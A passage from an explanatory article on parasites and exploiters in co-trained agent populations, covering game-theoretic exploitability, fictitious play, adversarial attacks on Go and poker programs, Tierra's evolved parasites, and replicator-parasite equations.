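# Parasites and exploiters in populations of co-trained agents

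## What parasites and exploiters are, and how exploitability is measured

Parasites and exploiters are programs or agents that do well at the expense of others they evolve or train with. A parasite reproduces or earns reward by using what another agent, its host, supplies, such as code, computing time or finished work. An exploiter wins through a weakness of particular opponents and may be mediocre against anyone else. Researchers have observed such agents since at least 1991, when parasites evolved among the self-copying programs of a simulation called Tierra. AlphaStar's developers later trained exploiters on purpose as practice opponents for their program, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Other researchers trained otherwise weak players to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. By 2026, researchers were also studying these problems in groups of AI agents built on language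 models.

In this literature, a population is a set of programs or agents that reproduce, train or undergo selection in each other's presence, such as a few hundred self-copying programs in one computer's memory. Co-training means training or evolving agents together, so that each is part of the others' environment, as when two simulated wrestlers learn by fighting each other. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, as the best-known Go programs did. Samvelyan (2024) explains in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that self-play is attractive because the opponent is always about as skilled as the learner, so training gets harder without anyone having to design the lessons.

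The simplest example of a parasite comes from biology. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018) models a mutant genome that can no longer make the enzyme that copies genomes, but is still copied by the host's enzyme. An example of an exploiter is a rock-paper-scissors player who throws only paper because the opponent throws rock too often.

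A parasite needs living hosts. The host population is a pathogen's only resource, as *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* points out, so a pathogen that kills too fast can cut off its own spread. Even so, experiments did not confirm biologists' earlier expectation that every disease grows milder with time. Faster spread often comes with more damage to the host, and *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains how the shape of that trade-off determines whether evolution favours moderate or maximum harm. Some parasites must kill their host to spread, though they too need another host to infect.

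In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so an exploiter has no stake in its victim doing well. The worse the victim plays, the more the exploiter scores, up to the most the game allows. The exploiter stops succeeding when the victim fixes the weakness or leaves the population. Game theory has an exact measure of exploitability for zero-sum games.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

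Write $u(p,q)$ for the average payoff of a player who uses strategy $p$ against an opponent who uses $q$. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that it picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities. In a zero-sum game the opponent receives $-u(p,q)$, so the best response to $p$, the reply that scores highest against it, is the one that leaves $p$ with the least:

$$b(p)=\arg\min_{q}\,u(p,q).$$

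A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(p^*,q^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$u(p,q^*)\;\le\;u(p^*,q^*)\;\le\;u(p^*,q)\qquad\text{for all } p,q.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the same payoff $v=u(p^*,q^*)$, the value of the game. The exploitability of $p$ is how far it falls below that value against its worst opponent:

$$E(p)=v-u(p,b(p)).$$

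This is the definition in Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), *Approximate Exploitability*, except that they average the shortfall over the two players' strategies.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game's value is 0, and at equilibrium both players throw each move a third of the time. If a player instead throws rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent who always throws paper beats rock and loses to scissors, averaging 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a round. Always throwing rock would average 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always throwing scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.3.

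The exploiter here is far more exploitable than its victim, because anyone who notices that it always throws paper can throw scissors and win a full point every round. The equilibrium player can't be exploited this way, but it also gains nothing from the victim's bad habit, since throwing each move a third of the time averages 0 against every opponent. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about an opponent who always throws rock. To profit from a weakness, a player has to leave the equilibrium, which usually makes that player exploitable too.

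### Answering the latest opponent, or all of them

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors trains only against its latest version and finds the best response each time. If the first version always plays rock, the next always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version wins every round against its predecessor, but because it plays one fixed move, its exploitability is 1, the worst possible.

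In a non-transitive cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) observe in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in a cycle.

An old remedy is to answer the average of everything the opponent has played so far. George Brown proposed this in 1951 under the name fictitious play. Let two identical learners start with rock, let each reply to the other's whole record, and let ties go to the move already in use. Paper comes next, but a single round of paper doesn't outweigh the record, so the learners stay with it for three rounds before scissors becomes the better answer. Then come six rounds of scissors, nine of rock, and so on:

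| Rounds played | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Best response to the record | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 / 3 / 0 | scissors | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 / 3 / 6 | rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 / 3 / 6 | paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 / 15 / 6 | scissors | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 / 15 / 21 | rock | 0.13 |

The last column is the best response's total score against the record, divided by the number of rounds. That total rises by only one point with each run of the same move, and the runs keep getting longer. After $t$ rounds the total is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{t}$, so the exploitability of the average is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that exploitability shrinks at least this fast under any tie-breaking rule, for rock-paper-scissors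 and a family of similar larger games.

Only the average of a fictitious player's moves becomes less exploitable. At any given moment, the player still makes a single fixed move, which has an exploitability of 1, and its moves keep cycling forever. Getting the lower exploitability requires playing the whole mixture of past versions, not just the newest one.

The learner that chases only its latest opponent also spends a third of its time on each move, so the mixture of its versions would be safe in plain rock-paper-scissors as well, but only because the game's symmetry puts the equilibrium at equal thirds. If a win with rock scores double, the equilibrium moves to 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. The learner still spends a third of its time on each move, and constant rock gains an average of 1/3 of a point a round against that mixture however long the training runs. The average of fictitious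 play does converge to the new equilibrium, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951 for every two-player zero-sum game.

Fictitious play may take a very long time to close the gap. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the $1/\sqrt{t}$ rate holds in all such games, so halving the gap would take four times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this even for games in which no ties occur. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then gave a game for every whole number $k\ge 2$ that has $(k+1)^2-5$ moves and in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$. With $k=4$, the game has 20 moves and halving the gap takes sixteen times as many rounds.

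Large training projects use an approximate form, in which the learner plays against randomly chosen frozen copies of its past selves. Samvelyan notes that much of this practice is wasted on copies that have become far too weak. Later versions of the method therefore more often select copies that still give the learner trouble.

### Skill, cycles and ratings

People rarely play rock-paper-scissors to find out who is better, because its moves beat each other in a cycle. Practice clearly helps in chess and Go, but these games may also contain some cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a single strength $f$, and the result depends only on the difference $f(A)-f(B)$. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole field.

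Elo ratings, the standard system in chess, keep only the strength. They assign each player one number $r$ and predict that A beats B with probability

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. No choice of numbers can reproduce a cycle.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the two parts fit together in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among players of that skill. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

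The middle can be very wide. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Each player could spend the opening placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Both players would then look up in a fixed table which number should win, and play to produce that result. The table can hold any pattern of results, including one enormous cycle. Nobody plays Go this way, and the proof shows only that the rules allow such a cycle.

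Their experiments are closer to practice. For each of several real games, they collected results among roughly a thousand players, mostly search programs of varying depth. They started a small population with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that still beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game. Nearly all populations above a certain size reached the strongest play, since a new member had to cope with many styles at once.

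The evidence from human games is more mixed. *JiangJun (2023)*, a paper on a program for Chinese chess, reports the spinning-top shape in over 10,000 online games, with most of the cycling at middling skill. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory (2023)* cites earlier findings of cycles in human chess and among Go programs. By contrast, *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) found that elite online chess looked fully transitive when the analysis kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even with a stricter cut-off. The chess findings may well be consistent, since the spinning-top shape is supposed to have less cycling among elite players.

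Even a perfectly transitive-looking table of results is weak evidence about exploitability, however. A rating summarises results against the opponents a player has faced, while exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents, including those nobody has built yet. An agent that always beats 99 of its 100 rivals and always loses to the last one has a high rating and the highest possible exploitability. If the hundredth rival were missing from the pool, the agent would have a perfect record, though it would be just as exploitable. The exploiter also doesn't have to be a strong player in general. The search programs in the spinning-top experiments differed in depth and random seed, and none had trained to beat a particular opponent.

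*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured the average score and the worst match of 43 hand-written programs, most of them from competitions held around 2000. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and each program tries to predict the other's moves from the earlier rounds. Against the whole field, PhasenBott won by an average of 232 points and Shofar by 152. But PhasenBott lost to its worst opponent by 112 points, while Shofar lost to its worst opponent by only 17.

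### What a trained attacker can establish

Finding the exact best response requires working through the whole game. This is barely feasible for the simplest form of two-player Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about $10^{170}$. Researchers usually freeze the victim and train an attacker against it instead, which is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The attacker's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response gains at least as much.

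A better attacker gives a tighter bound. When Lanctot and colleagues let the 43 programs attack one another, the most damaging opponent won 316 points a match on average, while the best of eight learning attackers, trained separately against each program, won 420. Timbers and colleagues built an attacker that combines search with a neural network, and in some games they could compare its results with the exact exploitability. It found 86% of the true value against a random player in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, and 69% against a hold'em player that calls every bet.

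An attack that fails completely is even harder to interpret. In chess, their attacker learned to beat an early checkpoint of a program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system, but made no progress against later ones. The researchers suspect it never won a first game and so had nothing to learn from. The later checkpoints may have been sound, or they may have had weaknesses this attacker couldn't find.

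In Go, the attack worked against a program that had won every test game against two established programs. The attacker led the victim to pass when the board was nearly full. The victim predicted a win with high confidence, but it lost under the computer scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the victim the game, so the flaw has more to do with ending the game than with fighting.

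Exploitability also fails to distinguish between some very different players. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. In their Go experiments, the attacker took longer to find an exploit the more positions the victim searched before each move, though it found one at every setting they tried.

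## Tierra: self-copying programs that evolved parasites

Researchers trained the attackers in the Go and poker experiments to find a weakness, but the parasites in Tierra evolved without anyone planning them. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra in 1990 to see whether computer programs could evolve freely. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, explained that in most earlier simulations of evolution, the simulator copied whatever survived selection by a built-in rule. A Tierra program has to copy itself, and nobody scores it. Ray argued that such programs would find ways of exploiting each other that a designer would never think of.

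He expected to spend years tinkering before anything interesting happened. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, complex communities appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

### The machine and its two permissive rules

Tierra is a virtual computer, a program that imitates a computer with its own machine language. Its programs can't run anywhere else. Ray wanted this partly because code that evolved directly on real computers might turn into viruses that were hard to remove. The programs live in a memory of about 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. Each program has its own simulated processor, with a few registers (slots that hold one number or address each) and an instruction pointer, which marks the instruction to run next.

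The simulated processors take turns on the real one. Ray could give every program the same number of instructions per turn, which favours short programs because they have less to copy. He could instead scale the number to each program's length, which removes that advantage. When programs fill about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up as they age, and they move up faster when their instructions fail.

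Variation comes from random errors. The system flips a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions executed. Copying adds roughly one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally produce the wrong result, for example by adding two to a number instead of one.

Two rules made parasitism possible. One is that any program may read or run any code in memory, but each program has the exclusive right to write in its own block and in a second block that it reserves for its offspring. In *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) identify write protection as Ray's main improvement on Coreworld, an earlier system based on the programming game Core War. Mutation in Coreworld produced many unstable programs.

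The other rule is that a jump in Tierra finds its destination by matching a pattern, whereas ordinary machine code jumps to a numbered address. A short pattern follows the jump instruction, built from two kinds of do-nothing instruction that can be written as 0 and 1. The system searches outward for the nearest complementary pattern, with every 0 and 1 swapped, and continues from there. A jump followed by 0001 therefore leads to the nearest 1110. The search can cross the boundaries between programs, and if it finds no match, it usually stops after 200 to 400 instructions, a distance of a few programs.

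Ray had other reasons for both rules. He added write protection to keep programs from destroying each other, and pattern matching, which he borrowed from the way protein molecules find each other by shape, to help the code evolve. Together, the rules let a program run a neighbour's code if the nearest match was there.

Each run began with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. Ray had written it to debug the simulator, and it does nothing except copy itself. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, lists it line by line:

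| Instructions | Function |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Pattern 1111, marking the start |
| 4–22 | Find the start and end patterns and subtract, to get the program's length |
| 23–39 | Reproduction loop: reserve memory for the offspring, call the copying routine, split off the offspring, repeat |
| 40–43 | Pattern 1100, marking the copying routine |
| 44–74 | Copying routine |
| 75–78 | Pattern 1110, marking the end |
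| 79 | Separator |

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one, because it measures its own length only once. After about 400,000 instructions, roughly 375 copies and their unfinished offspring fill the memory to the reaper's threshold.

### How one flipped bit makes a parasite

To find its own end, the ancestor searches forward for the marker 1110. The search skips the copying routine's marker, 1100, and finds 1110 at instructions 75 to 78. It returns the next address, 79, and the program adds one for the separator to get a length of 80.

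Instruction 42 is the third symbol of the copying routine's marker. Flipping its lowest bit changes the marker from 1100 to 1110, the end marker. The search then stops at instruction 43 and returns 44. The program adds one for the separator, so it calculates its length as 45 instructions and reserves that much memory for its offspring.

The mutant still contains a copying routine, but the routine has lost its marker, so the mutant's call goes to the nearest intact 1100, in a neighbouring program. Any processor can run the routine there. It copies from the address in one register to the address in another, and a third register holds the number of instructions still to copy. All three registers belong to the caller, so the neighbour's code copies instructions 0 to 44 of the mutant. Control then returns to the mutant, which splits off its offspring.

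The offspring, which Ray labelled 0045aaa, has no copying routine. It has the start marker, the measuring code, the reproduction loop and the altered marker, which now marks its end. It measures itself correctly as 45 instructions, but it can reproduce only when a host lies within search distance.

This mutation isn't especially rare. At Ray's settings, a copying error would flip that bit in roughly one birth in 5,000 to 12,500, or once every 4 to 10 million instructions executed. Background bit flips add more cases. Ray reported that parasites typically began to emerge within the first few million instructions. The laptop he used for most of his development work ran more than 12 million instructions an hour.

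The parasite runs the borrowed code on its own processor time, so it harms the host only through competition. The ancestor's copying loop executes about ten instructions for each one it copies, so leaving out 35 instructions saves about 350 of the 813 that a copy normally takes. Given equal processor time, the parasite multiplies faster and takes up memory that hosts would otherwise fill. Fortuna and colleagues prefer to call such programs cheaters and describe this relationship as the first ecological interaction to evolve in artificial-life software.

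### Resistance, takeover and cheating

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. Ray tested this by placing a single 0045aaa in the memory with a size-79 program on either side. The parasite reproduced for a while and then died out. When he replaced the size-79 programs with the ancestor, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely. In freely evolving runs, size-79 programs sometimes dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Ray inferred the resistance from these outcomes and didn't explain its mechanism.

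Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame the hosts' defences. The one that succeeded in Ray's tests descended directly from 0045aaa, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. Fourteen other programs of the same length failed against the same host, so length alone doesn't explain the success. In *immunity*, a short account of these contests, Ray (1996) describes a recurring pattern in which hosts evolved defences, parasites generally returned after a time, and the advantage shifted back and forth.

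A different adaptation got rid of the parasites altogether. Some programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, take over a parasite's processor and use it to copy themselves. His example has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's, and it can also reproduce without parasites.

When a parasite calls an ordinary host's copying routine, control returns to the parasite after the copy is made. The hyper-parasite's routine instead ends with a jump into its reproduction loop, so the parasite's processor keeps running the hyper-parasite's code. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy. When the parasite's processor runs this step, the hyper-parasite's location and length replace the parasite's in the registers. From then on, the processor copies the hyper-parasite.

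The extra measuring accounts for only about 26 of the 839 instructions the ancestor executes to make its first copy, but it harms the parasite far more than the parasite harmed its hosts. Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, distinguishes two resources that Tierra's programs can exploit in each other: the information in their code and their processor time. A parasite uses only its host's code, while a hyper-parasite captures the parasite's processor and thus its means of reproducing.

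After the parasites went extinct, the surviving programs were close relatives. Ray argued that these conditions favour cooperation, and programs that could reproduce only in groups soon dominated. One of them, 61 instructions long, returns to its measuring code by jumping to a pattern at the end of its genome instead of the beginning. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the jump lands in that neighbour's tail, and execution runs off the end of the neighbour into the start of the program that jumped. Without such a neighbour, the program fails to copy itself.

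This arrangement saved space, though it sounds fragile. The group-living programs were 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because they had cut their patterns from four symbols to three. Three symbols allow only eight patterns, and catching each other's jumps let the programs use some patterns twice.

Cheaters then invaded the groups. A cheater of just 27 instructions could sit between two cooperating neighbours and capture the instruction pointer as it passed between them. The cheater put its own location and length into the processor's registers, then sent execution to the next program at a point beyond the measuring code, so that program's copying routine copied the cheater.

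The sequence from the first parasite to the cheaters took about a billion instructions. This would have taken around 17 hours on the larger computers Ray used for long runs.

### Host and parasite numbers

To study how the populations affected each other, Ray switched off mutation. Evolution continued because the parasites copied sloppily, moving pieces of code between programs, so he also required every program to produce exact copies. He hadn't worked out how the mixing happened, but he suspected that parasites failed to distinguish living code from dead or half-finished code.

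In a memory that favours short programs, 0045aaa outbreeds the ancestor while hosts are plentiful and crowds the hosts out. Once hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach, so their calls fail. The failures move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover and the cycle starts again. Ray identified this as the pattern of the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of how predator and prey numbers rise and fall in turn.

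The scarcity of hosts also affects how the parasites themselves evolve. In *Tierra's missing neutrality*, Standish examined mutations that change a program's code without changing its behaviour. Most other mutations are harmful, so these neutral ones should be common among the programs that reproduce. Standish ran Tierra separately with each of its three kinds of mutation, collecting between 69,139 and 198,982 different genomes per run, and found fewer neutral changes among the successful offspring than expected.

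Standish proposes that parasites multiply until hosts are scarce, so a newly mutated parasite is likely to be born out of reach of a host, even if its code works. A simpler model, in which parasites reproduced twice as fast as hosts but only when next to a host, showed the same shortage of neutral changes among parasites over a broad range of settings. This result makes the explanation plausible, though Standish did not test it by removing parasites from Tierra itself.

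Adding a parasite also let more kinds of host survive. In Ray's two-way contests between hosts, those 80 or 81 instructions long coexisted with a host of length 79, while a host of length 93 died out after about 6 million instructions had been executed. Ray then put hosts of twenty different lengths into one memory and ran it for 30 million instructions, after which only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with the parasite 0045aaa added, sixteen size classes remained, fifteen of them hosts and one the parasite.

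Ray suggested that the parasite was acting as a keystone species, one whose presence keeps many others in the community. Later work with Tierra indicates that adding an enemy doesn't guarantee this. The dissertation *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation* introduced predators that had to take processor time from prey to survive and reproduce. Competing types of prey did not continue to coexist when predators attacked each type in proportion to its numbers. They often did when predators attacked the most common type disproportionately, because any type that became common then suffered heavier losses.

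With mutation switched on, communities under persistent, intensive predation were significantly more diverse than communities without predation. However, these predators were hand-designed and took energy from their prey, while Ray's parasite, 0045aaa, only used its host's code. The dissertation therefore shows one way predators can preserve diversity, but it doesn't explain how 0045aaa preserved it.

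### Selection for small size, and later runs

Ray explored the ecology in detail only in communities that favored short programs, where dropping the copying routine is particularly advantageous. The ancestor could also be shortened a lot, since 48 of its 80 instructions were pattern symbols. Ray later found a complete self-copying program of only 22 instructions, less than half the length of the first parasite. It needed to execute 146 instructions to make its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839. Much of the parasite's early advantage therefore came from competing with a host that was much longer than necessary.

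Communities developed differently when each program received processor time in proportion to its length. Programs of 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another 1 or 2 million executed instructions.

Allotting time by length also gave programs a new weakness to exploit, this one in the rules of the environment rather than in another program. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program 36 instructions long that reserved 72 instructions of memory for each offspring. The system allotted time by the size of the reserved block, so each offspring received twice as much time as its code warranted.

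At a mutation rate of one every generation or two, the genomes degraded and the community often died. Programs shrank fastest at one mutation every four generations. The greatest variety of program sizes coexisted at one mutation every eight or sixteen generations, and many of those sizes belonged to parasites.

Much of the evidence for the arms race consists of particular programs from particular runs. For the experiment with twenty host sizes, Ray reports one run with parasites and one without, and repeats might well have come out differently. When he reran the size-reduction experiment, changing only the random seed, the runs got stuck at different minimum lengths, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions. Anyone can check the step-by-step explanations of how each program works by following the code, but how often the same sequence would evolve again is much less certain.

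Parasitism has reappeared in later runs. In *Environmental bias forces parasitism in Tierra*, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015) identified four sources of bias in the system's evolution. They ran Tierra 6.02 in its original configuration and again with three of the biases removed, and the original innovations, including parasitism, persisted. Because the fourth bias remained, the experiment doesn't show whether parasites would evolve with all four removed.

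Ray's website has a list, *Tierra-like Systems*, of more than a dozen related projects by other programmers, but several are unpublished and the list doesn't include how often parasites evolved in them. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021) provides better evidence that parasites can evolve without Tierra's particular rules. It describes a different system that also begins with a hand-designed replicator. Short parasites arose almost immediately and, as in Tierra, had the advantage of being quicker to copy.

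## Replicator models: why parasites appear and when their hosts survive

Parasites have evolved both in Tierra and in systems with other rules. In *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) argue that parasites will sooner or later appear in any evolving population of replicators, and that the population won't stay free of them for long. Replicators are molecules or programs that multiply by copying, with occasional errors.

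Their example is a replicator, such as a strand of RNA, with two working parts. One part carries the instructions for a replicase, an enzyme that copies strands. The other is a short recognition signal that a replicase must find on a strand before copying it. If a replicase accidentally skips some of the replicase instructions, the new strand can't make a replicase. But it still carries the signal, so other strands' replicases copy it. It is also shorter, so copying it takes less time and material.

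The argument assumes that the two parts are separable, that replicases copy strands other than their own, and that shorter strands copy faster. Experiments with real RNA support the assumptions about separable parts and shorter strands. *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization* (2018) recounts Sol Spiegelman's 1965 demonstration that an enzyme called Qβ replicase can copy RNA outside a cell. The RNA in his experiments shrank over time, and Koonin and colleagues note that the end products were little more than a recognition signal. However, the experimenters supplied the enzyme, so these parasites had no host population to ruin.

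It is just as important that replicases copy other molecules, which Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) describe as altruistic in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*. If a replicase could copy only the strand that made it, a strand without instructions for making a replicase would leave no offspring.

### Why full protection doesn't last

A replicator would be completely safe if its replicase checked the whole strand, because any deletion would then spoil the signal. Yitzhak Pilpel, who reviewed the paper, asked whether hosts could get the same protection simply by placing the signal inside the replicase instructions. Koonin and colleagues answered that only a complete overlap protects the host. With a partial overlap, a parasite can keep the stretch that contains the signal and lose the rest.

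Checking the whole strand uses resources and brings no benefit while there are no parasites. The paper therefore predicts that replicators that save resources by checking only part of the strand will take over, which lets parasites back in. As evidence, it cites microbes, which lose their defence genes significantly more often than other kinds of genes.

The paper also includes an argument from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. A defence that compares strands has to clear its memory afterwards, so it must use energy. Another reviewer, Eric van Nimwegen, accepted the evolutionary argument but called the thermodynamics simply wrong. He wrote that replicators use up energy by their nature and that nothing suggests evolution minimises this. The revised paper kept the principle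 but changed "thermodynamic instability" to "evolutionary instability" in several places. The dispute matters little to the main argument, which requires only that defence use some of the host's resources, and real defences use many orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's minimum.

Van Nimwegen's other objections matter more. There might be no mutation that turns a fully protected replicator into one that needs fewer resources, in which case its protection would last. The paper calls this unlikely because recognition signals are simple and change easily. Fully defended hosts might also live alongside poorly defended ones, whose parasites would keep the defence worthwhile. Such a population would still contain parasites, so this objection weakens only the claim that perfect defence can't last.

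### The replicator–parasite equations

The paper's appendix turns the argument into two equations. Let $R$ be the number of hosts and $P$ the number of parasites. With a single decay rate $d$ for both, which simplifies the original slightly, the equations are

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{R^2F}{1+\alpha s}-dR,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{q\,RP\,F}{1+s}-dP,\qquad F=1-\frac{R+P/q}{K}.$$

Each host molecule also acts as a replicase, and a strand must meet a host to be copied, so the growth terms contain $R^2$ and $RP$. The parasite is $q$ times shorter than the host, is copied $q$ times faster and uses $1/q$ as much material. $K$ is the resource limit, and $F$ is the fraction of resources still free. A defence of strength $s$ divides the parasite's copying rate by $1+s$ and the host's by $1+\alpha s$, so $\alpha$ sets how much the defence also slows the host's copying.

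Suppose first that there is no defence, so $s=0$. Without parasites, the host population settles where each host's copying rate, $RF$, equals its decay rate, $d$. A newly arrived parasite copies at $qRF=qd$ and decays at $d$, so its numbers grow at rate $(q-1)d$. Any parasite even slightly shorter than its host can therefore invade.

Hosts and parasites can't coexist at steady numbers either. That would require $RF=d$ for the hosts and $qRF=d$ for the parasites, which can't both be true if $q$ is greater than 1. Berezovskaya and colleagues proved that in this case both populations die out.

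The $R^2$ term explains why the hosts don't recover once parasites become scarce. If $K=100$ and $d=9$, a host population without parasites can hold steady at 10 or 90. Between 10 and 90, the hosts multiply until they reach 90. Below 10, they meet too rarely to make up for decay, so they die out even if every parasite disappears. Tierra's hosts could recover from a parasite boom because each one could copy itself without a partner.

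With a defence, hosts keep the parasite out only if

$$\frac{1+s}{1+\alpha s}>q.$$

If a parasite is half the host's length ($q=2$) and $\alpha$, which sets how much defence slows the host's copying, is 0.1, the defence strength $s$ must exceed 1.25 to stop the parasite. At that strength, the host copies itself about 11% more slowly. A stronger defence stops shorter parasites but slows the host further, and hosts can't sustain themselves once $s$ exceeds about 17.8. Even at that limit, a parasite less than about 15% of the host's length would get through.

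In these equations every host has the same fixed defence, so they don't show a less defended mutant displacing the others. That step rests on the verbal argument, and it isn't obvious in a well-mixed population, where the mutant's replicase would copy its neighbours' strands as readily as its own. Berezovskaya and colleagues suggest, as a next step, letting the strength of the defence evolve.

A different model suggests that some parasites aren't worth resisting. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) models hosts that earn points by predicting a string of bits, and parasites that take those points by predicting the hosts' guesses. Hosts can get rid of parasites by making some guesses at random, but this makes their own predictions worse. In one set of simulations, parasites that took 0.4 points per correct guess died out without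 any such defence, and parasites that took 0.7 survived even when hosts guessed completely at random. Randomness helped hosts only against parasites that took an amount between these two.

### Coexistence through a different way of living

Berezovskaya and colleagues looked for changes to the equations that would let hosts and parasites coexist. Making the parasite directly harmful to its host didn't work, because any disturbance would upset the resulting equilibria.

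What worked was removing $F$ from the parasite's equation:

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{q\,RP}{1+s}-dP.$$

This describes a parasite that takes its materials from the host instead of competing for them in the surroundings, as many viruses do. With the numbers above and a defence of strength 9, the populations can settle at 45 hosts and 34 parasites. In the original equations, the same defence would drive the parasite extinct. If the parasite copies itself faster, the two populations rise and fall in a lasting cycle, and if it copies even faster, both go extinct.

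The paper concludes that in well-mixed populations, where every parasite can reach every host, a parasite must differ substantially from its host for the two to coexist stably. But a newly evolved parasite is only a damaged copy of its host, so it starts out in the situation that leads to collapse. The paper therefore suggests that early life probably had many false starts.

### Compartments and space

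Dividing a population into compartments limits the damage a parasite can do. *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization* models an experiment with a mixture of working RNA and parasites. In each round, researchers distribute the mixture among droplets, let the molecules multiply, keep the droplets with the preferred catalytic activity, and pool their contents for the next round. The paper identifies the parasites' growth advantage and the size of the compartments as the key parameters.

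Size matters because a droplet that starts with fewer molecules is more likely to be free of parasites. If 20% of the molecules are parasites, a droplet that starts with three random molecules has a 51% chance of containing none, compared with about 1% for a droplet that starts with twenty. Selection can therefore favor parasite-free droplets when droplets are small, because many exist, but nearly all large droplets are infected.

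Compartments that grow and divide can also survive parasites. In the simulations of *Reproduction of a Protocell by Replication of Minority Molecule* (2010), parasites arise by mutation inside each compartment. If the mutation rate isn't too high, a compartment splits before parasites have filled it, and the part with working molecules keeps growing, although some compartments are still lost to parasites.

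Competition between compartments can even reverse the advantage of being short. Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, simulated primitive cells that need several different genes to survive. The genes can join into chromosomes, but a chromosome of $n$ genes takes $n$ times as long to copy as a single gene, so separate genes multiply faster within a cell. But when the cell divides, its genes are split at random, and a daughter cell that lacks any of the required genes can't reproduce.

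Chromosomes spread in every case the researchers analysed. In a typical run with three essential genes, about half the population's genes ended up in chromosomes with one copy of each, and another 21% in chromosomes with two copies of each. The model assumes plentiful replicase, so it shows how cells can favour long sequences, but not how they would keep a shared replicase from disappearing.

Populations can also gain some of this protection without walls. If offspring stay near their parents, parasites can use up the hosts around them and die out locally while hosts elsewhere survive. In *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2008) found that replicator species in a spatial model separated on their own, and that parasites could help complexity evolve. Colizzi and Hogeweg later found that strong parasites indirectly improved the hosts' replication.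 When copying took longer, coevolving parasites became weaker, meaning that replicators copied them less readily.

### Stringmol

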